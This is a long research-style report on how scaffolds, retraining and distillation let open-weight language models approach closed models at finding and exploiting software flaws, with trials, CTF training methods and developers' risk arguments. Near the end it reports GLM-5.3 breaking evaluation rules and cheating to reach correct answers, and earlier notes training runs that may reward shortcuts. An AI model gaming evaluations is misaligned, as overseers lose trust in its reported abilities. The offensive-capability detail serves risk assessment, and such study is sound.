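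A scaffold that helps a model find flaws may not help it exploit them. Cloudflare tried several leading models in the same scaffold as Mythos Preview. The company says, in a passage quoted by ndurner, that the other models found interesting bugs and explained why they mattered, but stopped before linking them into a complete attack. Kimi K3 likewise never managed to run arbitrary code on ExploitBench. Success at finding flaws is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model can match the best closed models at exploiting them.

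### The dispute over Mythos's published findings

The most widely cited trial came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort (2026) tested eight small or cheap models on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The models were given the code of the vulnerable function, had no tools, and answered in a single reply. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fully explained a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, though Kimi K2 came close. Fort concluded that the competitive advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model".

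However, Fort had already chosen the function, so the models did not have to search for it. The OpenBSD prompt also told them which behaviour to consider. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested how much that narrowing matters in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It ran three closed models and two that it classed as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, eight times per test. The models received either the whole file or just the vulnerable function, without Fort's hints. None found either flaw reliably from the whole file. Given only the FreeBSD function, the three closed models identified the flaw in every run, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight. Given only the OpenBSD function,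 Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each identified all three conditions behind the flaw in just one of eight runs.

Narrowing the search helped Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus by similar amounts. This result supports Fort's view that choosing what the model sees is a large part of the job, but doesn't show that a scaffold helps weaker models more than stronger ones.

*System Over Model* describes a scanner that Fort then built to automate the narrowing. One model call summarises each file, a second looks for flaws, and several rounds of review are meant to reject false alarms. The scanner cannot run code or choose where to look next, so it examines every file. On the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-120B found the flaw in all three runs, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in two, and Qwen3-32B in one.

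These models did better with the scanner than stronger models did in Semgrep's test on the same file, but the two tests scored answers differently. Semgrep focused on the model's main finding, whereas the scanner could report several. In seven of eight runs, Opus 4.6 named the right function only after naming a different flaw. Fort had also written the scanner's prompts for memory errors in C and C++, and the FreeBSD flaw is one of these.

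The scanner's success on the FreeBSD flaw is also weak evidence that it could find harder ones. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that Fort did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner.

In the comments on that essay, Fort replied that AISLE's commercial system had found six flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, after Mythos Preview found one and the developers fixed it. This is evidence that AISLE's product works, but the comparison changes both the model and the scaffold, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Results also vary between projects. According to the essay, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, 271 of them attributable to Mythos Preview.

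### False alarms

After Fort published the first trial, a reader showed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw when given the repaired code. Fort then ran several models three times each on the repaired function. GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe every time, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. A model that always reports a flaw will find every real one, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it appears.

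False alarms matter most in large codebases, where few files contain a serious flaw. Let $\pi$ be the share of files with a flaw, $s$ the chance that a scanner reports a flawed file, and $f$ the chance that it reports a sound one. The share of reports that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one file in 1,000 has a flaw, and a scanner catches 90% of the flawed files but also wrongly reports 1% of the files without flaws. About 8% of its reports are correct. Catching every flaw would raise this to 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. A scaffold can therefore make a weak model much more useful by checking its answers.

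Fort's scanner appears to work partly this way. With it, GPT-OSS-20B raised no false alarms in three runs on the repaired FreeBSD code, but it missed the real flaw in one of three runs on the unrepaired code. It had not missed the flaw when given the function directly.

An outside test of Fort's scanner produced many more false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Gemma 4 31B reported 30 flaws and GPT-OSS-20B reported 21, but neither reported the known flaw. Only one of Gemma's 30 reports was a real defect.

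Gemma found the known flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the vulnerable file, and GPT-OSS-20B's review stage kept it in 11 of 14 repeat tries. The first misses were therefore partly bad luck, and a single run per model could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. But each repeat of a full scan can also add false alarms.

clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could actually reach the faulty code. It reduced Gemma's 30 reports to five and GPT-OSS-20B's 21 to four. Since the known flaw was not among Gemma's original 30, clearbluejar supplied it separately, and the new stage kept it in all five tests. This is good evidence that a scaffold can filter a weak model's output. It is weaker evidence about the complete scanner, because the researcher tested detection and filtering separately. The author also teaches a course on building such systems.

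A scaffold that filters out false alerts can also miss real flaws. Forescout ran RAPTOR, an open-source scaffold for security research, on the latest version of OpenNDS. RAPTOR produced 72 alerts and rejected 66 of them itself. A separate agent with access to a running copy of OpenNDS rejected four more, leaving two real, previously unknown flaws. But RAPTOR missed a serious flaw that Opus 4.6 had found with a plain prompt, because the scanning tools that supplied its alerts could not follow data between code written in two programming languages.

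### New flaws found with open-weight models

Finding an unknown flaw is more convincing than rediscovering a published one, which is a weak test because the tester knows where the flaw is and can adjust the scaffold until the model finds it. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, the security researcher Niels Provos reports new flaws and significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. He attributes the results mainly to orchestration, meaning how the scaffold divides and directs the work.

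In Provos's scaffold, IronCurtain, one agent decides what to investigate next from a journal of the other agents' results, without ever reading the source code. Each agent starts with a fresh context and loads what it needs from files, so a long investigation doesn't depend on one model remembering everything. The other agents read code to form a hypothesis, then test it by running a small program. This design addresses the lost state and fixation that researchers have found in logs of failed attacks.

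For one library, Provos replaced the Claude models with the open-weight GLM 5.1 and left the scaffold unchanged. The system found an 18-year-old flaw and wrote a test that confirmed it. Five runs with GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens, versus roughly 10 million per run with Claude Opus or Sonnet. GLM 5.1's lower prices kept the cost close to Sonnet's $30.

The trial shows that an open-weight model can find a serious unknown flaw when it runs inside suitable software. It doesn't show that GLM 5.1 matches Claude, because Provos reports no Claude run of the same search on that library. A smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow. Provos also used the stronger Opus 4.7 to assess how serious GLM's finding was. The workflow did not include building an exploit.

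When Provos reproduced Mythos's OpenBSD finding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw and Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed it with some manual guidance. The result is often wrongly attributed to open-weight models. Provos also knew the code unusually well because he had added it, including the flaw, to OpenBSD in 1998.

Fort's scanner also found new bugs. It examined about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, and produced hundreds of reports. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and sent several to the developers, who confirmed some. Fort later ran open-weight models on the file containing one of the new bugs, and GPT-OSS-20B found it in three of three runs and Qwen3-32B in two of three. Scanning two operating systems and running the benchmarks cost under $100 in total, not counting the reviewer's time.

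Newer open-weight models may need less help from a scaffold. PentesterLab (2026) describes how Winfunc found six flaws in the web server NGINX with open models and is now removing parts of its scaffold. Earlier versions of the scaffold gave the model detailed instructions for tracing data and checking whether a flaw was reachable, but current models can do more of that reasoning themselves. The scaffold still coordinates jobs, removes duplicates and validates findings. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did some of the Incalmo toolkit's work without being given the toolkit.

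### Trials that could show the gap closing

To show that a better scaffold closes the gap, a trial needs four results: an open-weight model and a closed model, each in a plain scaffold and in the better one. If $O$ and $C$ are the open-weight and closed models' scores, the gap shrinks by

$$(O_{\text{better}} - O_{\text{plain}}) - (C_{\text{better}} - C_{\text{plain}})$$

Suppose a scaffold raises an open-weight model's score from 30% to 50% and a closed model's from 50% to 70%. The open-weight model now matches the closed model's old score, but the gap between them is still 20 points.

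Three companies published figures for some or all of these results. The trials in the table use different measures, so only comparisons within a trial are meaningful. A dash means the company did not test that combination.

| Trial and measure | Model | Plain scaffold or prompt | Better scaffold or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRLabs, number of reported flaws | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 |
| | GLM-5 | 28 | 54 |
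| | Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 17 |
| | Qwen 3.6 35B | – | 49 |
| Semgrep, F1 score | GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 39% | – |
| Hacktron, score weighted by severity | GPT-5.5 | 49% | 89% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 46% |
| | DeepSeek V4 | – | 69% |
| | GLM-5.2 | – | 60% |

#### SRLabs

Only the SRLabs trial has all four results. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl compared models on a financial application with about 150 source files and a voting application with about 85. Qwen 3.6, running on a laptop, reported 49 flaws in the financial application and 34 in the voting application, while Claude Opus 4.6 reported 43 and 26. Nohl concluded that a local model was "almost" comparable with leading cloud models, but only with the right scaffold. Claude helped build that scaffold by writing Qwen's step-by-step prompts from file lists and other descriptions of the software.

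Nohl also had three models review the financial application, both with one large prompt and with several smaller ones. Splitting the review nearly doubled the number of flaws reported by Claude and GLM-5 but raised the small Gemma model's total by only 42%. The gap between Claude and Gemma widened from 10 reported flaws to 26.

Counting only flaws rated critical or high raises Claude's total from nine to 11 and Gemma's from three to eight, which narrows the gap from six to three. Neither measure is reliable, because these are raw reports that include false alarms, and the models rated the severity of similar problems differently. For example, Qwen rated unprotected ballot results as low risk, while GLM-5 rated them as critical. The models also ran in different tools. SRLabs ran its experiments twice, and security experts and developers reviewed the quality of the findings, but the published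 totals don't separate real flaws from false ones.

#### Semgrep

False alarms do affect the scores in Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). The task was to find places in real open-source applications where one user could reach another user's data. Semgrep scored each model by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that it reports):

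$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If software has 20 real flaws and a model reports ten flaws, of which seven are real, the model's precision is 70%, its recall is 35% and its F1 is about 47%.

GLM-5.2 scored 39% in a simple scaffold with a prompt that suggested how to search. The four other open-weight models scored only 17% to 23%. Semgrep gives Claude Code's score as 32%, which is close to the average of two entries in its results, 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with Opus 4.8 or 4.7. Semgrep's own pipeline, which first lists where the application accepts requests and then directs the model to those places, scored 53% with Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT-5.5.

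Since GPT-5.5 scored only 20% with the plain prompt, the pipeline may have tripled its score. Semgrep ran no open-weight model in the pipeline, so the trial does not show whether GLM-5.2 would have gained as much. The trial consisted of one task and one run, and Semgrep warned that it was not a like-for-like comparison of the models.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) was less careful, reporting that GLM-5.2 had performed on par with leading US models in tests by Semgrep and Graphistry. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 challenges, level with some closed setups, but Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own scaffold. eWeek also noted that these tests do not show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at building exploits.

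#### Hacktron

In Hacktron's trial, *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models in the company's scaffold on Fider, a web application whose developers had recently fixed 15 flaws. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but did not test any open-weight model in a plain scaffold.

In Hacktron's scaffold, DeepSeek V4 (69%) and GLM-5.2 (60%) beat GPT-5.5 in Codex (49%). Results like this are behind the claim that the scaffold matters more than the model, but this one is based on very few flaws. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in Codex each found seven of the 15 flaws. The published scores are consistent with weights of five for a critical flaw, three for a high-severity flaw and one for a medium-severity flaw. With those weights, GLM-5.2's 11-point lead comes from finding one more critical flaw and one fewer medium-severity flaw.

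GPT-5.5 also improved with the same scaffold, going from seven flaws to 11 and raising its score from 49% to 89%, 20 points ahead of the best open-weight model. Opus 4.8, also a closed model, gained only three points, possibly because its safeguards interfered. Every open-weight model and both Claude models missed one critical flaw that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found in the same scaffold. The scores measure only recall, so false alarms do not lower them.

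#### Iozzo's trial

*How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, by Iozzo, makes the strongest claim that a scaffold closes the gap. Iozzo compared five open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.7 on four versions of a well-known flaw called crackaddr: the original source code, a rewritten version, a compiled program, and a compiled program deliberately made hard to read.

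With Claude Code alone, every open-weight model except GLM-5.1 did significantly worse than Opus. The open-weight models took more turns than Opus on most versions and were less likely to write a test program to confirm whether an input triggers the flaw. Iozzo then added a scaffold to organise the analysis and ran each model ten times on each version. The scaffold closed most of the gap on the harder versions. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, and Iozzo attributes this to post-training because GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5.

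The finding is plausible because a scaffold can require a testing step that a model tends to skip. But all four versions contain the same flaw, and every model recognised the original from its training data. The improvement also narrows the gap with Opus only if Opus received the same scaffold or had no room left to improve.

### Open-weight models in attackers' tools

Incident reports show that attackers use AI, but give much less detail about which part of an attack depended on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. By May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use of generative models. Neither finding shows whether attackers benefited more from better models or from better software around them.

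Forescout found that users of underground forums had largely abandoned specialised criminal models for commercial services and open-weight models that they could run locally. However, forum posts only show what people recommend to each other, which may not work in an attack.

The clearest case is a campaign against FortiGate firewalls that Amazon described in February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical skill used several commercial AI services to compromise over 600 devices in more than 55 countries in about five weeks. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* adds that the attacker moved on when a network had strong defences. An attacker who can switch targets like this can tolerate an unreliable agent.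 Amazon took the attacker's failure to persist against strong defences as a sign that AI had provided efficiency and scale but not deeper skill.

Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* reports that separate researchers found some of the attacker's files on an exposed server, including output from Claude and logs that indicated the use of DeepSeek. The operation centred on ARXON, a custom-built server of a type that connects AI models to outside tools and data. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to them, so the attacker may have used that paid access rather than running an open-weight copy. The logs also don't show how the campaign would have gone with only one of the models, or without ARXON.

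## Training open-weight models to work as agents

A scaffold does not change the model itself, but anyone who has the model's weights can also retrain it, which can change how reliably it completes each step and how well it recovers from errors. The same training may also teach security skills, so one cannot tell from a higher score alone whether the model became more reliable, better at security, or both.

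### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied two ways of retraining models for hacking tasks. In imitation, they collect runs in which an agent succeeded and train the model to reproduce them. If $h_t$ is everything the agent had seen by turn $t$ and $a_t$ is what it wrote next, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

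where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model would write the same thing. If the runs include mistakes and repairs, the model can learn how to recover as well as how to attack.

In reinforcement learning, the model practises. It attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In simplified form, each attempt $i$ has an advantage equal to its score minus the average for the group:

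$$A_i = R_i - \bar R$$

If the attempts all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Suppose a model makes four attempts and succeeds with probability $q$ on each. The chance of getting both successes and failures is $1 - q^4 - (1-q)^4$, which is about 88% when $q$ is 50% but only 4% when $q$ is 1%. Training that rewards only success therefore works best on tasks the model can already do sometimes, and it makes the model more reliable at them. To learn harder skills, the model needs partial credit, examples, or gradually more difficult tasks.

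CTF puzzles suit both methods because a program can check the flag. But a correct flag does not show how the agent found it, and Milner and colleagues warn that nobody examines the agent's steps before a run becomes training data. If the agent took a shortcut, a model that imitates the run may learn the shortcut.

### Three methods from 2025

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated attacks. They collected 6,188 written solutions to past CTF puzzles and had two copies of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 act out each one. One copy played the contestant while the other played the computer, using the solution to make up realistic output and give an occasional hint. This produced 9,464 usable runs that ended with the right flag.

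The same lead researchers then built real practice environments, described in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). Their software automatically turned 658 archived puzzles into working environments. Two open-weight models solved 274 of the puzzles, in some cases with a published solution as a hint, and the team kept 486 successful runs for training.

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in two stages. The model first earned rewards for matching the commands in more than 500 expert walkthroughs. It then practised on live CTF tasks, earning a large reward for finding the flag and small ones for commands that worked.

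| Method | Model | Test | Before | After | Closed model in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | 323 CTF tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 43.3% |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 323 CTF tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 39.0% |
| Pentest-R1 | 8B DeepSeek-R1 model | Cybench, best of three attempts | 7.5% | 15.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15.0% |
| Pentest-R1 | 8B DeepSeek-R1 model | AutoPenBench, best of three attempts | 3.0% | 24.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.3% |

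The 323 tasks come from three benchmarks of different difficulty. Cyber-Zero raised the number that Qwen3-32B solved from 71 to 108, but 75 of the 108 were high-school puzzles. On the 40 professional-level Cybench tasks, Qwen3-32B's total rose from two to seven, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved ten.

Pentest-R1's tie with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench depends on the setup. Kong and colleagues allowed 15 turns per attempt, and Claude solved 15% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. In the CTF-Dojo study, which used a different scaffold and allowed 40 turns, Claude averaged 30% per attempt. Pentest-R1 therefore matched Claude at about half the score Claude reached in the CTF-Dojo study.

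In Pentest-R1, training seems to have improved the model's reliability more than its skill. On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 simulated break-ins, the number of tasks the model completed rose from one to eight, while the share of intermediate steps it completed rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%. This evidence is weak, however, because an agent can finish a task by a route that the list of steps does not cover.

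Imitation helped in the first two studies but not in the third. When Kong and colleagues trained their model only to copy the walkthroughs, it solved no more tasks than before. One possible reason is that the Cyber-Zero runs include failed attempts and debugging, while published walkthroughs mostly show the route that worked. The studies also used different models and amounts of data, which could also explain the different results.

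Training a model for one kind of agent work did not always help it with another. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5 model that other researchers had trained to repair software. It solved 12.7% of the CTF tasks, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. A 7-billion-parameter version solved none because it no longer followed the scaffold's instructions.

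These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86% of Cybench without retraining by outsiders, while the best model that Zhuo and colleagues trained had solved 20%.

### What a small budget can add

Researchers at Princeton University and their colleagues measured what an attacker could gain with very little computing power (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*). They limited the attacker to eight GPU-hours, or one high-end AI chip running for eight hours, which cost less than $36, and allowed no help from stronger models or outside information. The main test was a set of 36 high-school CTF puzzles, and the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved an average of 58% of them per attempt.

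The budget raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to over 80%. Most of that gain came from repeated attempts, though about seven of the 36 puzzles remained unsolved after ten attempts each. In another method, the model read the record of its last failure and rewrote its instructions before the next attempt. This method used each attempt more efficiently but also left about seven puzzles unsolved after ten attempts.

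Self-training was the only method that changed the model's weights, and it helped less. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from separate practice puzzles. They report that the retrained model did better on the test puzzles, but the average number of failures per run did not improve, at 16.2 before training and 16.8 after. Longer training doubled the number of runs in which the agent kept repeating the same output, from 0.9 to 1.8. A model trained only on its own successes can become less likely to try something else when its first idea is wrong.

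Changing the scaffold worked better for single attempts. When the model redesigned its own workflow, average failures fell from 16.2 to about 13.

Outside the laboratory, attackers can make repeated attempts only against a target they can reset or copy, such as a program on their own machine. A live network may lock an account after several failures, so Wei and colleagues treat such networks separately and count only the success rate of a single attempt. Much of the 40% gain disappears against these networks.

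The result also comes from easy puzzles. On Cybench, the same agent failed about 37 of 40 tasks per run, whether it had 20 or 30 turns.

### GLM-5 and GLM-5.1

Developers' own releases show that much more post-training can raise a model's hacking scores substantially. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.1 in April. TechBriefly (2026) describes GLM-5.1 as a post-training refinement of GLM-5, so the two share a base model. On CyberGym, where the agent must trigger a known flaw, GLM-5 scored 43.2% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on the public leaderboard, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai submitted both results and used Claude Code as the scaffold each time.

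Post-training is the main candidate for explaining the 25-point gain, since neither the base model nor the scaffold can easily account for it. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because a Z.ai table reproduced by Novita AI lists GLM-5 at 48.3%, five points above its leaderboard score. Some setting other than the model must have differed between Z.ai's own tests.

If post-training had made GLM-5.1 a better agent in general, its scores on other long tasks should have risen too. The next table combines Novita AI's figures with those in *GLM-5.1 Excels in Long-Horizon Agentic Coding*, a summary of Z.ai's announcement.

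| Test | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, leaderboard | 43.2% | 68.7% | 2.9 |
| CyberGym, Z.ai's table | 48.3% | 68.7% | 2.3 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole software project) | 35.9% | 42.7% | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 55.1% | 58.4% | 1.1 |
| Tool-Decathlon (using many software tools) | 38.0% | 40.7% | 1.1 |

Scores on the general tests improved much less than the CyberGym score. This suggests that Z.ai's training added something specific to security, or to the kind of work CyberGym involves. The second explanation is plausible because an agent on CyberGym can try one input after another and find out at once whether the program crashed, so persistence helps. According to the same summary, GLM-5 stopped improving early on a long programming task, while GLM-5.1 kept making gains over 1,200 turns.

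There is also some evidence against better agentic skill. In a forum discussion titled *GLM-5.1*, the benchmark maker Gertlabs reported that the model's single answers were more impressive than its work as an agent, though this was an early comment based on incomplete data. A breakdown of the training data would be the most direct way to settle the question, but Z.ai has not published one.

Whatever changed, it did not make GLM-5.1 good at building exploits, since the model rarely got further than triggering a flaw on ExploitBench.

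Post-training later improved exploitation much more in GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. However, slides summarising the launch, also titled *GLM-5.3*, say the training included finding vulnerabilities, so the gain was not purely a side effect of training on general programming. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) adds that Z.ai trained the model in simulated developer workstations, on tasks that other AI agents had built. This resembles CTF-Dojo's method on a far larger scale.

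### The distillation hypothesis about Kimi K3

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, separately accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3.

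The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on Claude's answers could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general agent work but little exploit development. A model trained on them would be weak in the same area.

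Kimi K3's scores fit this account. It never ran arbitrary code on ExploitBench, while the leading US models did so on about half of the flaws. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the US models' safeguards, so their tests measured abilities that a company collecting Claude's public answers would rarely see.

An ordinary lag would produce the same scores, though. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only about six points more than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Nobody has suggested that filtered outputs from a rival held back GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, which also never ran arbitrary code in Lee and Brumley's plain scaffold.

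Other tests suggest that Kimi K3 does not lack exploit skills in general. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve one of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, where GLM-5.2 had solved none. Irregular concluded that Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models, but more in reliability and efficiency over long runs than in basic security knowledge. Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws, so it may also trail them in advanced skills.

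A distilled model can do as well as its teacher, or better. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, compared GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, from which critics say Z.ai distilled it. GLM-5.1 did better overall on ten private scenarios based on real flaws that Lebovic's team had found. Opus 4.6 may have refused some of the work, which would make the comparison less informative. Cyber-Zero is a clearer example. Qwen3-32B learned from DeepSeek-V3's runs and then solved 33.4% of the CTF tasks across three benchmarks, compared with 30.3% for DeepSeek-V3. On Cybench, the hardest of the three, DeepSeek-V3 still led by 27.5% to 17.5%.

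Even if the accusations are true, they may not explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. No one has published an experiment that properly tests this by training one copy of a base model on filtered outputs and another on unfiltered ones. The weakness need not be permanent, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on ExploitBench through post-training alone.

### What outside groups can repeat

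Small groups can retrain small models, as Kong and colleagues did with only two high-end chips. The strongest open-weight models require far more memory. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, about 24 times as many as Qwen3-32B. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill 19 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Kong and colleagues used, and full retraining needs several times as much memory. Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, needs less memory than full retraining, but the whole model still has to run.

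A well-funded company or a government could afford this training, and OpenAI has retrained its own gpt-oss models to estimate what a capable attacker could achieve. For most other groups, the gains from 2025 are a poor guide to what training would achieve, because they came from small models with low starting scores. A model that already solves most CTF puzzles has less to learn from more of them.

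It is also unclear whether training on CTF tasks helps with longer attacks. None of the three 2025 studies tested its models on a cyber range. Zhuo and colleagues used runs of at most 32,768 tokens, while AISI allows 100 million on The Last Ones, about 3,000 times as many. More than a third of the CTF-Dojo puzzles are cryptography, which gives little practice in moving from one machine to another. The best evidence of transfer is again from Pentest-R1. Training on CTF tasks alone raised the number of AutoPenBench tasks it solved from one to three. Training on both CTF tasks and the walkthroughs of complete break-ins raised it to eight, so the walkthroughs probably contributed much of the gain.

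Training directly on long attacks would be expensive. Kimi K3 finishes The Last Ones in about one run in ten, so collecting 486 successful runs, as many as CTF-Dojo used, would take nearly 5,000 attempts. At $46 each, AISI's price for a GLM-5.2 run, that would cost about $220,000. Every run would cover the same network, so a group would also need many different ranges, or software that builds them automatically, as CTF-Dojo does for puzzles.

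Developers appear to have overcome some of these obstacles. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests, although it broke the rules in separate evaluations. Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, also found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). An outside group that wants a better hacking agent may therefore gain more by downloading the next open-weight release than by retraining the current one.

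## Developers' risk assessments and the claim of parity with rivals

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so some developers test the model's hacking ability first. They often compare the model with others that anyone can already download. If those are just as capable, one more release seems to add little danger.

### The parity argument

Step by step, the argument runs:

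1. A release is dangerous only to the extent that it lets attackers do things they could not do before.
2. Attackers can already download a rival's weights, and nobody can take those weights back.
3. The new model is no better at hacking than the rival.
4. Publishing the new model therefore adds little danger.

The conclusion follows if "no better at hacking" describes what attackers could achieve with each model after choosing their own tools, budget and retraining. Let $E_N$ be that level for the new model and $E_R$ for the rival. Attackers can use whichever model is better, so the release adds

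$$\Delta = \max(0,\ E_N - E_R)$$

Developers cannot observe $E_N$ or $E_R$, only test scores from a particular scaffold and budget. Equal scores imply a small $\Delta$ only if the test understates both models by similar amounts, and often it doesn't. On ExploitBench, for example, the same automatic reminders helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Counting only the danger a model adds beyond existing models is also questionable. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that solves three percentage points more tasks than the best one available. Each could honestly report that its model was about as good as its rivals, yet after ten releases the best model available to attackers would solve 30 percentage points more tasks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore advise developers to weigh a model's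 absolute danger as well. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend regular reviews of how far capabilities have risen over successive releases.

### When equal scores hide added danger

Suppose a new model and its rival both answer 70% of a set of security questions correctly. During an attack, the rival completes each step correctly 90% of the time and the new model 97% of the time. By the compounding formula, the rival finishes about 3.4% of 32-step attacks and the new model about 38%. Releasing the new model would therefore give attackers an agent that finishes about 11 times as many attacks, despite its equal score on the questions.

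Attackers who can retry freely on their own copy of a system could make up the difference by running the rival model about 14 times, but a live network may not allow that many attempts.

An agentic test can hide the same difference if it counts only the best of several attempts. A model that solves a puzzle on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, and a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will do so almost 100% of the time. The two models get nearly equal scores, although the second is three times as likely to succeed on any single attempt.

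Z.ai's own results show GLM-5.3 nearly level with two open-weight rivals on one test but well ahead of one of them on two others. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro (83.3%) and Kimi K3 (80.0%). But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, and in two hours on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 built 105 working exploits while Kimi K3 built 36.

Part of the ExploitGym gap comes from how Z.ai set the time budget. It converted each model's output into hours using the model's typical speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Ignoring the time spent running commands, GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens in two hours, while Kimi K3 needed almost six hours to write as many. In six hours, Kimi K3 solved 70 tasks. With roughly equal tokens, GLM-5.3's lead shrinks from 69 tasks to 35. Speed helps an attacker in a hurry, but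 it depends on the hardware as well as the model.

Models can also tie because a test has become too easy, as Cybench did. Epoch AI notes that near-maximum scores may at first have hidden Claude Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in exploit development.

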